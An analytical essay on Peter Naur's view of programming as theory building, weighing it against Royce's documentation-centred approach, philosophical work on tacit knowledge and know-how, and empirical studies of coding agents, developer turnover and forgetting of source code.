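# Programming as theory building and the loss of understanding in legacy systems

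## What did Naur mean by the theory of a program?

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1928–2016) held that programmers chiefly produce their own understanding of a program. He called this understanding the program's theory and considered it more important than the code or any documentation. If he was right, a company can keep all its files and still lose the most important part of its software when a few people leave. The view is a little surprising from someone who helped create the programming language ALGOL 60 and after whom Backus–Naur form, a notation for the grammar of programming languages, is partly named. Naur received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, in 2005.

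Program text, or source code, is the set of instructions that programmers write in a language such as COBOL or C. People can read it, and a program called a compiler translates it into a form that a machine can run. Documentation is the prose and diagrams that go with the text, including specifications, design notes, user manuals and comments in the code. Maintenance is all the work that people do on a program once it is in use, including repairs and changes to suit new tax rules, customers or machines. A legacy system is software still in use that is hard to change, often because the people who understood it have gone.

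The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and its agencies have typically reported that about 80 percent of this goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 69 legacy systems, it identified 11 as most in need of modernization. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) lists them, and they range from a 23-year-old system at the Department of the Interior to a 60-year-old one at the Department of Defense. Two Treasury systems, aged 51 and 59, run on COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people have the skills to support. Naur had a different worry, which hiring does less to relieve, because a fluent COBOL programmer who joined the Treasury would still not know why these particular programs do what they do.

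### The view he opposed

One remedy is to write more down. Royce, who had spent nine years on software for spacecraft missions, recommended this in *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970). His first rule for managers was "ruthless enforcement of documentation requirements". If he reviewed a project and found its documents seriously deficient, he advised replacing the management and stopping all other work until the documents were up to standard. He argued that before coding starts, the documentation is the design, and that without it there are only people thinking and talking, which he rated as "of some value, but not much".

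Royce thought good documentation would let people who hadn't written a program test, run and redesign it. If someone objected that only the designer understood a program well enough to test it thoroughly, he took that as a sure sign of poor documentation. Yet he also wanted at least one person on every project to understand the whole system deeply, and he thought that writing the overview document would help that person do so. In his scheme, good documentation would produce understanding and then make it less necessary.

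Naur answered this way of thinking in a keynote address at the Euromicro conference in Copenhagen in August 1984, published as *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argues against the general notion that programming is the production of a program and certain other texts, which he calls the production view, but he does not discuss Royce. On his own Theory Building View, the programmers' knowledge comes first and any documentation is "an auxiliary, secondary product". He also counts later changes to a program as part of programming, because a program has to match some activity in the world, and that activity will change, so the matching is never finished. In a 2011 interview, quoted in *Adding Methodological Testing to Naur's Anti-formalism* (2012), he still describes program development as the building of "a certain understanding, a theory".

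### Two cases

Naur's evidence is two stories, each of which he either lived through or heard from people with first-hand contact.

The first example is about a compiler that group A had written for a language L, and that worked very well on a computer X. Group B had to produce a compiler for L + M, a modest extension, on a different computer, Y. It decided to start from group A's program and signed a contract for support, which covered full documentation, annotated program text, a good deal of written design discussion, and personal advice. Group B then worked out how to add the extensions and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group A found that the proposals made no use of facilities that the compiler's structure already offered and the documentation discussed at length. Group B had instead designed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity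 of the original. Members of group A saw this at once and could suggest simple solutions within the existing structure.

With that help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without group A's guidance. About ten years later, a member of group A found that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that many shapeless additions had made it useless.

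In the second story, the program is a large real-time system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines in each installation. Its maker adapted each installation to the customer's sensors and displays. The programmers who installed the system and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since it was being designed. To diagnose a fault, they relied almost entirely on their knowledge of the system and the annotated program text, and they could not think of any other documentation that would help. Other groups of programmers, who ran particular installations, had the documentation and full guidance from the maker's staff on using the system. They still regularly had difficulties because they had not properly understood the documentation, and the programmers who diagnosed faults could easily resolve these difficulties when consulted.

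This evidence is thin, because Naur gives no names, dates or measurements and chose the cases himself. The cases are still well chosen, because it is natural to blame lost understanding on poor documentation, and the compiler's programmers had documented their work well. The documents may have been bad in some way Naur does not mention, or group B may have read them in a hurry, though he calls the group "highly motivated". The fault finders also had years of practice that the operators lacked, which might matter more than whether knowledge is in the head or on paper.

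Naur's claim has a weak form, that programmers usually do not write down the theory of a program, and a strong form, that they cannot. The compiler story shows more than a failure to write things down, because group A had documented a great deal, including the facilities that group B overlooked. But it does not show that every set of documents would fail every group of readers, so Naur needed an argument from philosophy to support the strong form.

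### What Naur took from Ryle

Naur used "theory" in a practical sense, rather than to mean a body of abstract statements. He took this sense from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* (1949) compares having a theory to having a pen. A person with a pen can write even when she is not writing, and a person with a theory is prepared to state it or apply it when the occasion comes. A student who has mastered Euclid's theorems can recite them, but can also use them to solve further problems, answer objections and find the size of a field. A theory can also be simple. Ryle's example is a housewife who uses a tape measure to find out whether a carpet will fit a floor. Her theory shows in what she tells her husband and in which way round she lays the carpet.

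Following Ryle, Naur distinguishes between doing something intelligently and having a theory of it. People who do something intelligently, such as telling jokes, speaking grammatically or fishing, do it well and can correct their own lapses. Someone who has a theory of the activity can also explain it, justify it, answer questions about it and argue about it. Naur attributes this second kind of knowledge to programmers.

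Such knowledge includes particular cases as well as general laws. Naur, citing the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, says that understanding Newton's mechanics takes more than knowing that force equals mass times acceleration. A person must also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise similar cases when she meets them. Much of the paper depends on this point. Naur thinks that nobody can reduce such similarities to criteria, any more than the similarity between two faces or two tunes, and he concludes that nobody could put the theory of a program fully into words. Here he seems to differ from Ryle, who describes theorists as regularly stating their theories in prose.

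### What the programmer can do that the documents cannot

In an invented example, a town council's payroll program pays staff every two weeks, to the cent, except that it rounds street cleaners' pay down to the whole dollar. A single line checks for department 41 and drops the cents. Years ago, the council overpaid its 200 street cleaners by $50,000 in total and agreed with their union to recover the money by rounding down their pay until the debt was clear. Rounding costs each cleaner about 50 cents a payday on average, or roughly $2,600 a year for the whole department, so repayment will take some 19 years. The program text contains the rounding rule but nothing about the settlement.

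Naur lists three areas in which a programmer's knowledge goes beyond the documents. First, the programmer can relate the program to the world. She can say what each part of the text corresponds to outside, and where and how the program handles anything outside. In the payroll program, she can name the settlement that explains the odd line, or find the line when someone mentions the settlement. Most of the world has no counterpart in the text, and Naur adds that only someone who understands that wider world can decide which parts of it are relevant.

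She can also justify each part of the program. The rounding comes last, after the program has worked out pension contributions, because the union would not accept smaller pensions. The payslip shows no separate deduction because the council considered one and decided that it would start the quarrel again. Reasons like these, along with the alternatives that the designers rejected, are the program's rationale. Naur accepts that a justification may draw on design rules, estimates and comparisons, but he says the programmer ultimately relies on direct, intuitive knowledge to judge whether the rules suit the case.

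The last ability is to respond well when someone asks for a change. Suppose the council decides to pay everybody monthly, without mentioning street cleaners. A newcomer alters the pay calendar and leaves the line about department 41 alone, and all the tests pass. But the rounding now happens 12 times a year instead of 26, so the department repays only about $1,200 a year, and a debt with ten years left to run will last for more than twenty. The programmer who has the theory sees the problem as soon as she hears the request, because she knows what the rounding is for. Naur would say that she perceives how the new demand resembles, or fails to resemble, what the program already does. The resemblance is between things in the world, so comparing pieces of text will not show it.

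A short comment beside the line, giving the settlement and the sum, might well have saved the newcomer. The example therefore illustrates only the weak form of the claim, in which the missing knowledge was easy to write down but nobody had done so. The strong form concerns questions that the comment's writer would not have anticipated. In either case, Naur's list gives a practical test of whether a person has the theory of a program. She should be able to explain what some part of it stands for in the world and why it is built that way, and then make a change that the original programmers did not plan for.

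### Why changes cost so much and do such damage

Editing the text is not the main cost of changing a program, but Naur suggests that people expect changes to be cheap because text is easy to edit. He compares programs with other complicated things that people make. Hardly anyone modifies a television set, and altering a building is so expensive that it is often cheaper to pull it down and build again. He also expects little from building flexibility into a program in advance, because someone has to design, write, test and describe each option, and an option is useful only if the circumstances it was meant for arise. The council's programmers could easily have made the pay interval adjustable, but they are much less likely to have thought of tying it to the street cleaners' debt.

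The Theory Building View also accounts for what happened to the compiler over ten years. Programmers can usually make a given change in many ways, all of which produce the correct behaviour. Some extend the design naturally, while others are patches that ignore it, and Naur holds that only a programmer with the theory can tell which is which. A team without the theory can therefore ruin a program through a series of changes that each work. Naur also says that simplicity and good structure have no meaning apart from the theory, because calling a program text simple means comparing it with other texts that would have done the same job, and those exist only in the programmer's understanding. This seems too strong, since programmers often recognise a tangle in code they have never seen before. However, they may not be able to tell whether a clumsy-looking passage is there for a good reason.

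### Program life, death and revival

Since the theory belongs to people, Naur proposes to describe the state of a program by the state of its team. A program is alive as long as a team that has its theory controls it, and above all controls changes to it. It dies when that team dissolves, though it may go on running and producing useful results. The payroll program dies when its last programmer retires, even if it still pays everybody correctly on the next payday. The death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can answer intelligently. Age has little to do with it. By this definition, a program can be dead after two years if its programmers have moved on, or still alive after 60 if it has had an unbroken line of them, so a list like GAO's cannot show which systems are dead.

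Naur says that to keep a program alive, newcomers have to take over its theory by working closely with people who already have it. Reading the program text and the documents is not enough. He compares this to learning to write or to play a musical instrument, where the student practices under supervision. Even then, the theory may gradually change, because team members differ in background and ability and some are always leaving.

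Revival is the rebuilding of a dead program's theory by a new team. Naur calls revival from the documentation alone "strictly impossible", but adds that the need will seldom arise, since a new team will nearly always include, or be able to find, someone who knows something of the original theory. He expects revival to be costly at best, and the new theory may differ from the old one and so fail to fit the program text. He advises discarding the text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh. He thinks this is more likely to produce a program that lasts, at the same cost or perhaps a lower one, because building a theory around someone else's code is slow and frustrating and leaves the programmer torn between the text and her own ideas. He offers no figures for this, and he did not have the evidence needed to settle whether new teams do better by starting again. Royce had also warned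 that managers might have to junk working software to make quite modest changes, but only where the documentation was missing, whereas Naur gives much the same advice even when it is complete.

Naur therefore thought that a programmer is not a replaceable component in a production process. He complained about a 1982 study of changes to a large commercial system with 500 programmers, which described every change in detail but did not examine whether it mattered how long the person who made it had worked on the system. He wanted programmers to have permanent positions and a standing like that of engineers or lawyers. He also denied that there could be a right method for the main part of their work, if a method means a fixed sequence of steps that each end in a document. A theory in someone's head has no natural first or second part, and the person who has it can present it in many ways, depending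 on the question.

Naur assumes that people come to understand a program by building it. In *Theory of Developer Momentum*, Starr, Mann and Storey (2026) observe that with AI tools, creating code and understanding it "are no longer naturally coupled". *Knowledge as Code* (2026) takes the opposite position from Naur, placing the theory mainly in the code because AI agents retain nothing between sessions.

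### Programs that nobody wrote

Neural networks never had a program text. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the network does its task well. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, points out that ordinary software goes from a plan to source code to the file that the machine runs, whereas training goes directly from a goal to a finished network. In Naur's terms such a program has never been alive, since no team ever had its theory, and the researchers who now study the insides of networks are trying to build one for the first time. They work largely with features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that seems to stand for something, such as a curve or a car, though Olah admits that he has no fully satisfying definition. A circuit is a set of features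 together with the weights that connect them, as when detectors for windows and wheels feed into a detector for cars. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn of a gap between "seeing a feature and understanding the computation", and think that better tools have made it larger. There may also be a gap in understanding between the researchers who study a network and everyone else. Olah told his audience that he knew what unit 4C447 was in one network because he had spent so long studying it, and that they would not know.

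## Is it true that the theory cannot be written down?

Naur says in one place that documents proved insufficient to carry a design, and in another that the theory of a program "could not conceivably be expressed". The first remark is about a few programs he knew, while the second covers every possible program. He does not distinguish these from an intermediate claim, that programmers could write the theory down but it would not be worth the effort and expense. This is a version of the weak form, since it allows that somebody with enough time and money could do it.

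Different evidence would refute each claim. To test whether programmers usually leave the theory unwritten, a researcher could ask what various parts of a few hundred working systems are for and why they are built that way, then count how often the answers are in the documentation. One well-commented payroll program would be little evidence either way.

The claim that the theory takes too much work to write down is false for this council if the notes save more work than they require. A comment explaining the street cleaners' rounding would take perhaps ten minutes to write. But the programmer doesn't know which line will confuse a newcomer, so she would have to explain them all. If the payroll program embodies 3,000 decisions, that would take 500 hours, and somebody would then have to keep the notes up to date.

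One clear success would refute the claim that nobody can write the theory down. A team that had never met a program's original programmers would have to learn it from its text and documents, then explain, justify and change it as well as they could. *Adding Methodological Testing to Naur's Anti-formalism* (2012) objects that Naur's criticism of formal methods depends on human psychology and therefore cannot be tested. The objection has some merit, because if the newcomers succeed, a defender of Naur can say that they built a new theory, and if they fail, a critic can blame the documents. The test is fair only if somebody decides beforehand what the newcomers have to do and what they may already know.

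### The argument in steps

Naur's argument for the strong form is short, but he spreads it over several pages. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
2. Nobody can reduce such resemblances to criteria.
3. If nobody can reduce something to criteria, nobody can express it as rules.
4. So no set of rules contains the theory of a program.
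5. Program text and documents can convey only what rules can express.
6. So nobody can get the theory from the program text and documents.

Naur more or less states the first four, and he commits himself to the last when he says that reviving a program from its documentation alone is impossible. He never states the fifth, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The opening premise is true of some changes but not others. If the tax rate goes up by a point, a newcomer can find the number and change it, but when the council moves to monthly pay, she has to see that fewer paydays mean fewer roundings. Naur could readily accept this, because he cares about the hard changes.

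Naur's comparison with the likeness between two faces is less convincing now that phones recognise their owners' faces by running a program. A program is a set of rules, although training produced most of these rules and nobody could apply them by reading them. The premise still holds if "criteria" means something a person can read and use, which is probably what Naur had in mind. Even then, a program's theory may not be like a face. In the payroll case, if somebody asked the programmer about paydays, she would say at once that any change in their number changes how fast the cleaners repay their debt. That is a good criterion, but she cannot write out in advance every such criterion for every request the council might make. She may therefore be able to answer each question in words, even though no document contains all the answers. This is a real limit on documents, but a much milder one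 than the theory being impossible to express.

### Rules for following rules

Naur supports the argument with a regress from Ryle. If acting intelligently meant following rules, then following those rules intelligently would take further rules, and so on without end. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he could apply that one stupidly too. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the same point with instruction manuals. A person who follows one needs to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. Some skills have to work without instructions, because otherwise she would also need instructions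 for reading the instructions.

Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that one version of the regress assumes people must consider a fact before they can act on it. Carl Ginet objected that someone leaving a room can turn the knob and push, acting on her knowledge that this opens the door, without thinking about that fact. Jason Stanley argues that if using a fact requires further know-how, then using know-how should too, so Ryle's own view also leads to a regress. Julia Tanney defends Ryle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. She replies that if people apply facts automatically, we still have no explanation of why they apply them well rather than badly, which is what the appeal to facts was meant to provide.

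The outcome of this dispute may not matter for Naur's purposes. Even if the regress is sound, it shows only that rules are useless to a reader who has no skills at all. The same is true of cookery books, and people do learn to cook from them. The newcomer to the payroll program can read, do arithmetic and write COBOL, and she knows what a trade union is. Nobody, including Royce, ever proposed documents that would work for a reader without such skills.

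### Learning from examples on paper

So the argument depends on the unstated premise that documents can convey only what rules can express. This looks false, because documents can also contain examples. Kuhn, whom Naur cites, thought that students of mechanics learn to see one situation as like another by working through problems, and textbooks print many of those problems. Naur himself says that the quality of a programmer's theory depends largely on her familiarity with model solutions of typical problems. Ryle denies that a teacher can hand over a skill as she would a fact, and says that experts can only show what they know. Yet he thinks teachers can instil skills through exercises, aided by criticism and by "examples and precepts". He also says it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed.

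The payroll programmer could leave a casebook of perhaps twenty past requests. For each one, it would give the change a newcomer would be tempted to make, what the programmer did instead, and why. One entry could describe the year when the council added an extra payday at Christmas and the street cleaners repaid slightly more than planned. Somebody who had read that entry would have a good chance of seeing the trouble with monthly pay, even though the casebook never mentions it. She would be seeing a resemblance, as Naur says a programmer must, and she would have learned to see it from a text.

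In the essay *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics reads Naur's compiler story as one in which the second team had the same information as the first but did not know which parts mattered. If a compiler offers simple ways to add features, codepoetics argues, its developers should be able to write documentation that leads a newcomer to them. That is plausible, but the essay describes no test of it.

Naur could still reply that a reader can draw more than one lesson from any set of examples, and that someone learning from a book may draw the wrong one with nobody there to correct her. This is a good reason to prefer a teacher. But exercises with answers and tests that a machine can run make up for some of the difference, so the objection is about how well documents teach rather than whether they can. Naur gives good reasons to think that a theory is more than a set of rules, but he does not show that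 people cannot learn it from a text. If the strong form of the claim is true, it must be for some other reason.

### Which parts are tacit?

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gives one such reason in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). He observes that people know some things they cannot tell. He can say that he knows how to ride a bicycle, but he can't tell anyone how he keeps his balance. He explains this by what people attend to. Someone reading a letter from a friend attends to the news and relies on the shapes of the words, which she hardly notices. Polanyi calls her awareness of the news focal and her awareness of the shapes subsidiary. People can tell what they attend to, but they are unsure or ignorant of what they merely rely on. When they turn their full attention to such a detail, it loses the meaning it had for them.

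Similarly, a programmer tracing a wrong payslip attends to the fault and relies on a feeling for where such faults usually come from. But Polanyi claims only that a person cannot attend to a thing and rely on it in this way at the same time. That does not rule out going back over the search afterwards, with a colleague asking questions, to work out what she relied on, though she may get it wrong.

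In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the British sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by the reason it stays tacit. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but don't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or have never realised that others lack it. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body and brain, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people learn it by living there, as cyclists learn how drivers behave in their own city's traffic. Collins considers collective knowledge the hardest to make explicit.

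Most of what the payroll programmer knows is relational. She could have explained the settlement, the $50,000, the order of the calculations and the rejected deduction in five minutes, but she didn't because everyone in the office knew about them at the time. Little of her knowledge is somatic. After twenty years she may spot a wrong total at a glance, but a newcomer can find the same error more slowly. Some of it is collective. If the council pays the street cleaners a one-off bonus for clearing snow, the settlement doesn't cover whether the program should round that down too. The answer depends on what the council and the union would each think fair, which changes over the years, and a document can record only what they thought when somebody wrote it.

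The union's sense of fairness remains after the programmer retires, and her successor can learn it by asking the union or working at the council for a while. The successor can't so easily recover things the programmer never mentioned to anyone. In this example, the knowledge lost is what she could most easily have written down, while the knowledge that is hardest to write down mostly survives. A large team might be different, because it can have its own conventions that are lost when it breaks up.

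### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue in *Knowing How* that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. Part of their argument is that "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same grammatical form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper". The second sentence means that Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. On their view, knowing how to swim is knowing that some particular way of swimming is a way you yourself could swim.

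The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an obvious objection with a story. A swimming instructor points at somebody in the pool and tells a pupil that she could swim that way too. The pupil believes this, and it is true, but she may still drown if she falls in. Defenders of the view reply that she has to grasp the fact in a practical way, or "under a practical mode of presentation". Critics find this obscure, or suspect that it assumes the very ability it is meant to explain. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it more precise by using computer programs as a model. On her account, a person represents a task practically when she breaks it down into steps she can already carry out. Other critics point out that French and Italian speakers say somebody "knows to swim", without any word for "how". Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, thinks that Stanley and Williamson give no reason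 to take their proposal seriously.

After brain surgery, the patient known as H.M. could no longer form memories of new facts, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. This suggests that a skill can improve without any new facts. But the skill was not enough on its own, because H.M. could not begin a trial until somebody told him again what the task was.

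The dispute over whether skill is knowledge of facts does not settle whether the strong form is true. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that it is, it doesn't follow that programmers could write the whole theory down. The pupil by the pool has heard the fact and cannot swim, and some defenders of the view accept that nobody can pass on a practical grasp of a fact just by telling it. If Ryle is right that skills are something different, newcomers might still learn them partly from books. Swimming is also a poor model for programming in one respect. A person can swim well without being able to explain anything, but on Naur's definition a programmer who can explain nothing does not have the theory. Explanations and justifications are things that people say, so a good deal of a program's theory ought to be easier to write down than a swimmer's skill.

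### Does the code carry the theory?

The software researcher Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm thinks that much of the theory is already on the page, in the code. In *Knowledge as Code* he defines his subject as knowledge in a programming language, or in a data format that machines can read, which somebody can check by running it. He compares code with speech, writing and the weights of language models on thirteen properties. Code gets a "yes" on all of them. The others do less well:

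| Property | Question | Speech | Writing | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Does the knowledge exist when nobody has it in mind? | no | yes | yes |
| Transmissibility | Can one holder copy it to another without loss? | no | yes | yes |
| Precision | Do two competent readers recover the same content? | partly | partly | no |
| Expressiveness | Can the medium state most of what people know? | yes | yes | yes |
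| Inspectability | Can a reader find a given piece and read it? | no | yes | no |
| Editability | Can someone correct one piece and leave the rest alone? | no | yes | partly |
| Provenance | Is there a record of where each piece came from? | no | yes | no |
| Composability | Can one piece build on another by reference? | no | yes | partly |
| Executability | Can the medium do what it describes, without a human interpreter? | no | no | no |
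| Verifiability | Can a machine check whether a piece is valid? | no | no | partly |
| Reproducibility | Can anyone repeat the check later? | no | partly | partly |
| Generativity | Is the medium also an instrument for getting new knowledge? | no | no | partly |
| Scalability | Does producing and checking knowledge in it go quickly? | no | partly | partly |

The total depends on the choice of properties, and several of these favour anything that a machine can run. If the list included whether a medium records why people made a decision, a different one might score highest.

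Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, forget everything between sessions. Monperrus therefore argues, against Naur, that the code has to hold most of the theory. This assumes that a theory of the programs agents write exists somewhere, but nobody may have one.

Monperrus's evidence comes from his own work with coding agents between February and October 2026. He collected 29,260 trajectories, which are logs of everything an agent did and saw in a session. The agents wrote about 1.74 million lines, of which 80.6 percent were code or structured data and 19 percent were prose. About a quarter of the lines of code belonged to probes, small programs that an agent ran once to find something out and never saved. In one session, an agent automating the messaging service Telegram created a channel, printed the service's reply, saw where the new channel's identifier appeared, and wrote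 a parser to extract it. He calls this learning by execution.

Monperrus searched 24,957 edits to saved files for distinctive numbers and names that had first appeared in the output of a program the agent had run. He found them in 11.6 percent of the edits, which made up 27.9 percent of the edited lines. To see how many links would arise by chance, he matched sessions with unrelated ones and found links in 0.12 percent of edits. Another 31.4 percent of edits drew on code already on the disk. He attributed the other 57 percent to the agents' prior knowledge, which includes whatever they had read by other means.

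He also checked whether the knowledge lasts. He replayed 400 old probes, but most could not run or could not give an answer in the new setting. Of the 109 that provided evidence about the world, 78 (71.6 percent) gave an answer that still held. Agents had written 41 of his software projects entirely. Five of these had tests that ran, and all of those tests passed, while 33 had no tests. These results come from one researcher who worked mostly on Python prototypes and had told his agents to write tests.

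The measurements count against a sweeping version of Naur's view. The shape of Telegram's reply is a fact about how a program relates to the world, which is part of the program's theory, and the agent wrote it down in a form that a machine can check. But such a fact was never a good example of what the strong form says cannot be written down. Monperrus did not test whether a person or an agent, given one of these programs, could explain it, justify it or change it well. He also removed the comments from each edit before looking for matches, so his measure leaves out the place where a programmer is most likely to give a reason.

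### Reasons and rejected alternatives

Monperrus accepts that a machine cannot execute goals, values or the reasons behind a choice, but he says that code carries them in comments, names and documentation. Because he counts comments as part of the code, he concludes that code contains both what a program computes and why. He also grants that no machine checks a comment, so comments are no more verifiable than any other prose. By his own table, then, a program's rationale, which Royce would have called documentation, has the seven properties of writing but lacks the ones that make code special.

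The programmer could still put more into the payroll code than the bare line about department 41. She could include the debt as a balance that starts at $50,000, falls with every rounding and stops the rounding when it reaches zero. She could also add a test that fails if the cleaners are not on course to clear the debt within 20 years of the settlement. If a newcomer then switches the council to monthly pay with ten years left, the expected end of the debt moves back by more than a decade and the test fails, so the newcomer finds out before anyone receives a payslip. A comment might not have prevented the mistake, because the newcomer could have skipped it.

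But she has to make the test pass, and the natural way is to add a small monthly deduction to each street cleaner's payslip. The debt is back on schedule, all the tests pass, and the council is quarrelling with the union again. The running code contains the solution the council chose but not the one it rejected. A version history might preserve an alternative that somebody programmed and then removed, but the council rejected the deduction in a meeting, so it would not appear there. A sentence of prose could easily record that decision, so the example still supports only the weak form.

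### Two uses of Popper

Both sides claim support from the philosopher Karl Popper, who distinguished three worlds: physical objects, mental states, and the objective contents of thought, such as theories and arguments. Naur remarks that a theory in Ryle's sense is an example of what Popper called unembodied objects of World 3, and so has "a defensible philosophical standing". Monperrus borrows Popper's idea of "knowledge without a knower", which exists in books, journals and libraries, and adds code to the list. Naur concludes that a program's theory is inseparable from people, while Monperrus concludes that it can exist outside them.

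Naur's appeal to Popper is the stranger of the two. World 3 is by definition separate from anyone's mental states, but Naur also says that the theory is part of the "mental possession" of each programmer. If the theory is an object in World 3, two programmers can have the same one, and it is hard to see why a third could not recover it after both had left. Monperrus's argument also has a difficulty, because he defines a knowledge medium as a material form from which a knower can recover the knowledge, which still requires a reader. The payroll program's files could preserve the rounding rule for a hundred years, but how much of the theory they preserve depends on what the next programmer can work out from them, and Monperrus's experiments did not include such a programmer.

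## What is lost when programmers leave or forget?

Programmers often inherit code from people they can no longer ask about it. Robillard, in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* (2021), interviewed 27 developers and managers who had been in this position. Seventeen worked in the maintenance department of a multinational company, and the others at two small firms, one running accounting software and the other selling online sales systems. He asked them about times they had needed information that only a few colleagues had, or that people had forgotten or lost.

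Robillard drew 41 situations from these interviews and sorted them by whether the departure was sudden or anticipated, permanent or temporary, and complete or partial. A departure was complete if nobody could get answers from the person any more, and partial if they still could. Death is the clearest example of a complete departure. In one partial departure, a retired developer left his contact details and offered to write down what his successors ought to know. Even two weeks' notice felt sudden to one team, because their colleague had just built a new function that nobody else had learned. Holidays are temporary, but they caused similar trouble when a request came in that only the absent person had ever handled.

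Developers could also forget a system while still working at the company. One architect said that if he emailed a developer about a feature the developer had built ten years earlier, the developer would reply that he had no idea what the architect was talking about. At the online sales firm, four developers worked full time on a project until the client cut the work to a few hours a month. The firm kept the project, but its developers later found that they had forgotten things they had never written down.

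The sales firm's developers were losing the theory while they still had the job, which complicates Naur's definition of program death as something that happens when the team dissolves. The payroll program could die in the same way if the council gave its programmer other work for ten years. A program might also outlive its team for a while if the people who left still answer questions about it.

### What the remaining staff missed

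Robillard's participants lacked knowledge similar to what Naur said only a program's own programmers have. After one colleague left, his team "never knew what should be the right behavior". When a customer complained about a function, the maintainers could find out from the code what it did, but not whether the customer or the code was wrong. Sometimes only the original designer could say whether a request fitted the design. Others had to guess why developers had done something in a particular way or ignored certain cases. Participants also lacked knowledge of the customer's business, which one architect distinguished from knowledge of software.

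All the accounts of guessing at intent came from the multinational. When Robillard sent his findings to the participants, someone at the accounting firm was troubled that a developer would have to work out what a piece of code was for. Small firms may have less of this problem, or may not have had it yet.

Most of the interviews support only the weak form of Naur's claim, that the theory is usually not written down. Interviewees complained that documents were missing, out of date or scattered. In one case, a colleague's recordings had disappeared in the clean-up after he left. Another developer sometimes had to ask an expert where the documentation was. An architect said his team had no problem when it had a document that explained the feature.

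Two remarks hint that some knowledge of a program can't be written down. One developer said that even when the knowledge is available, there is still "some fine tuning in the heads of people". A manager at the accounting firm had taken notes on a program without having to run it, and later had to puzzle out what they meant. But this is weak evidence that nobody could have written the knowledge down, because better notes might have prevented the problem.

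Robillard grouped the consequences of knowledge loss under four themes: lacking guidance and information, relying on documentation, working with colleagues, and recreating the knowledge. Recreating the knowledge was possible but slow. After an incomplete handover, one developer spent three or four days, perhaps working more than eight hours a day, just finding where a problem lay. Staff at the accounting firm interviewed accountants and compared what a program did with what their own company did. Like the street cleaners' union, the accountants were still there to ask. They could explain what the program should do, but probably not why its programmers had chosen one design over another.

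Interviews like these can't show how common such losses are, and Robillard did not try to estimate it. Eight of the nine participants who answered his follow-up survey agreed that his description of departures fitted their experience.

### How quickly do programmers forget their own code?

The nineteenth-century German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described forgetting with a simple formula:

R = e^(−t/s)

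Here R is the share of the material a person still remembers, t is the number of days since she studied it, and s is her memory strength, also in days. After s days she remembers about 37 percent of it. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues tested whether this formula fits programmers.

Krüger and colleagues invited 722 developers from ten open-source projects and kept 60 of the 78 responses. Each developer named a file they had worked on and, without opening it, rated from 1 to 9 how well they knew it. The researchers treated a rating of 3 as 30 percent and took the date of the developer's last edit from the project's version history. If a developer gives a 3 to a file she last edited 78 days ago, her memory strength is −78 / ln 0.3, or about 65 days.

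That was also the median for the 27 developers who had edited their file on only one day. At this rate, half the knowledge is gone after about 45 days (65 × ln 2), and a quarter is left after about 90 days.

The formula fitted the whole group badly, because people who kept coming back to a file often still knew it well months later. Familiarity rose with the number of days on which a developer had edited the file (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly) and with the share of its lines the developer had written (0.55). How closely developers said they followed other people's changes made no difference, although some may only have read the notifications. These results fit Naur's view that programmers learn a program by working on it, but the developers rated their own familiarity and may have overestimated it.

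The 65-day figure is not a reliable measure of how long a program's theory lasts. The rating scale ran from barely knowing a file's purpose to knowing its purpose, use and structure, so the assumption that programmers forget purpose last was built into it. The lowest possible rating was 1, yet the formula gives less than 10 percent retention after 150 days. After a year it gives 0.4 percent, which fits poorly with a payroll programmer who still remembers the street cleaners' settlement after two decades.

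### Which knowledge lasts?

Two years later, Krüger and Hebig, in *What Developers (Care to) Recall* (2020), tested what developers remembered instead of relying on ratings alone. They asked 17 developers about their own systems without letting them look at the code. The interviewer and each developer then checked the answers together.

On average, the answers were 80 percent correct. Developers did best on the system's architecture (its main parts and how they fit together), averaging at least 79 percent on every question about it. They were also good at saying what a file was for and which data it changed. They did worse on the details of single methods, the named blocks of code that carry out one task, with average scores ranging from 55 to 75 percent. Fewer than half could correctly say how large a file was or when it had last changed.

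So these developers mostly kept the knowledge closest to Naur's theory and lost what anyone could look up. They also tended to remember the kinds of things they considered important. How well a developer answered questions about a file was not significantly related to how long ago she had last edited it. The developers' ratings of their own knowledge did not correlate significantly with their scores either, though with 17 people only a strong correlation would have been detectable. Both results are reasons to distrust a forgetting curve based on self-ratings.

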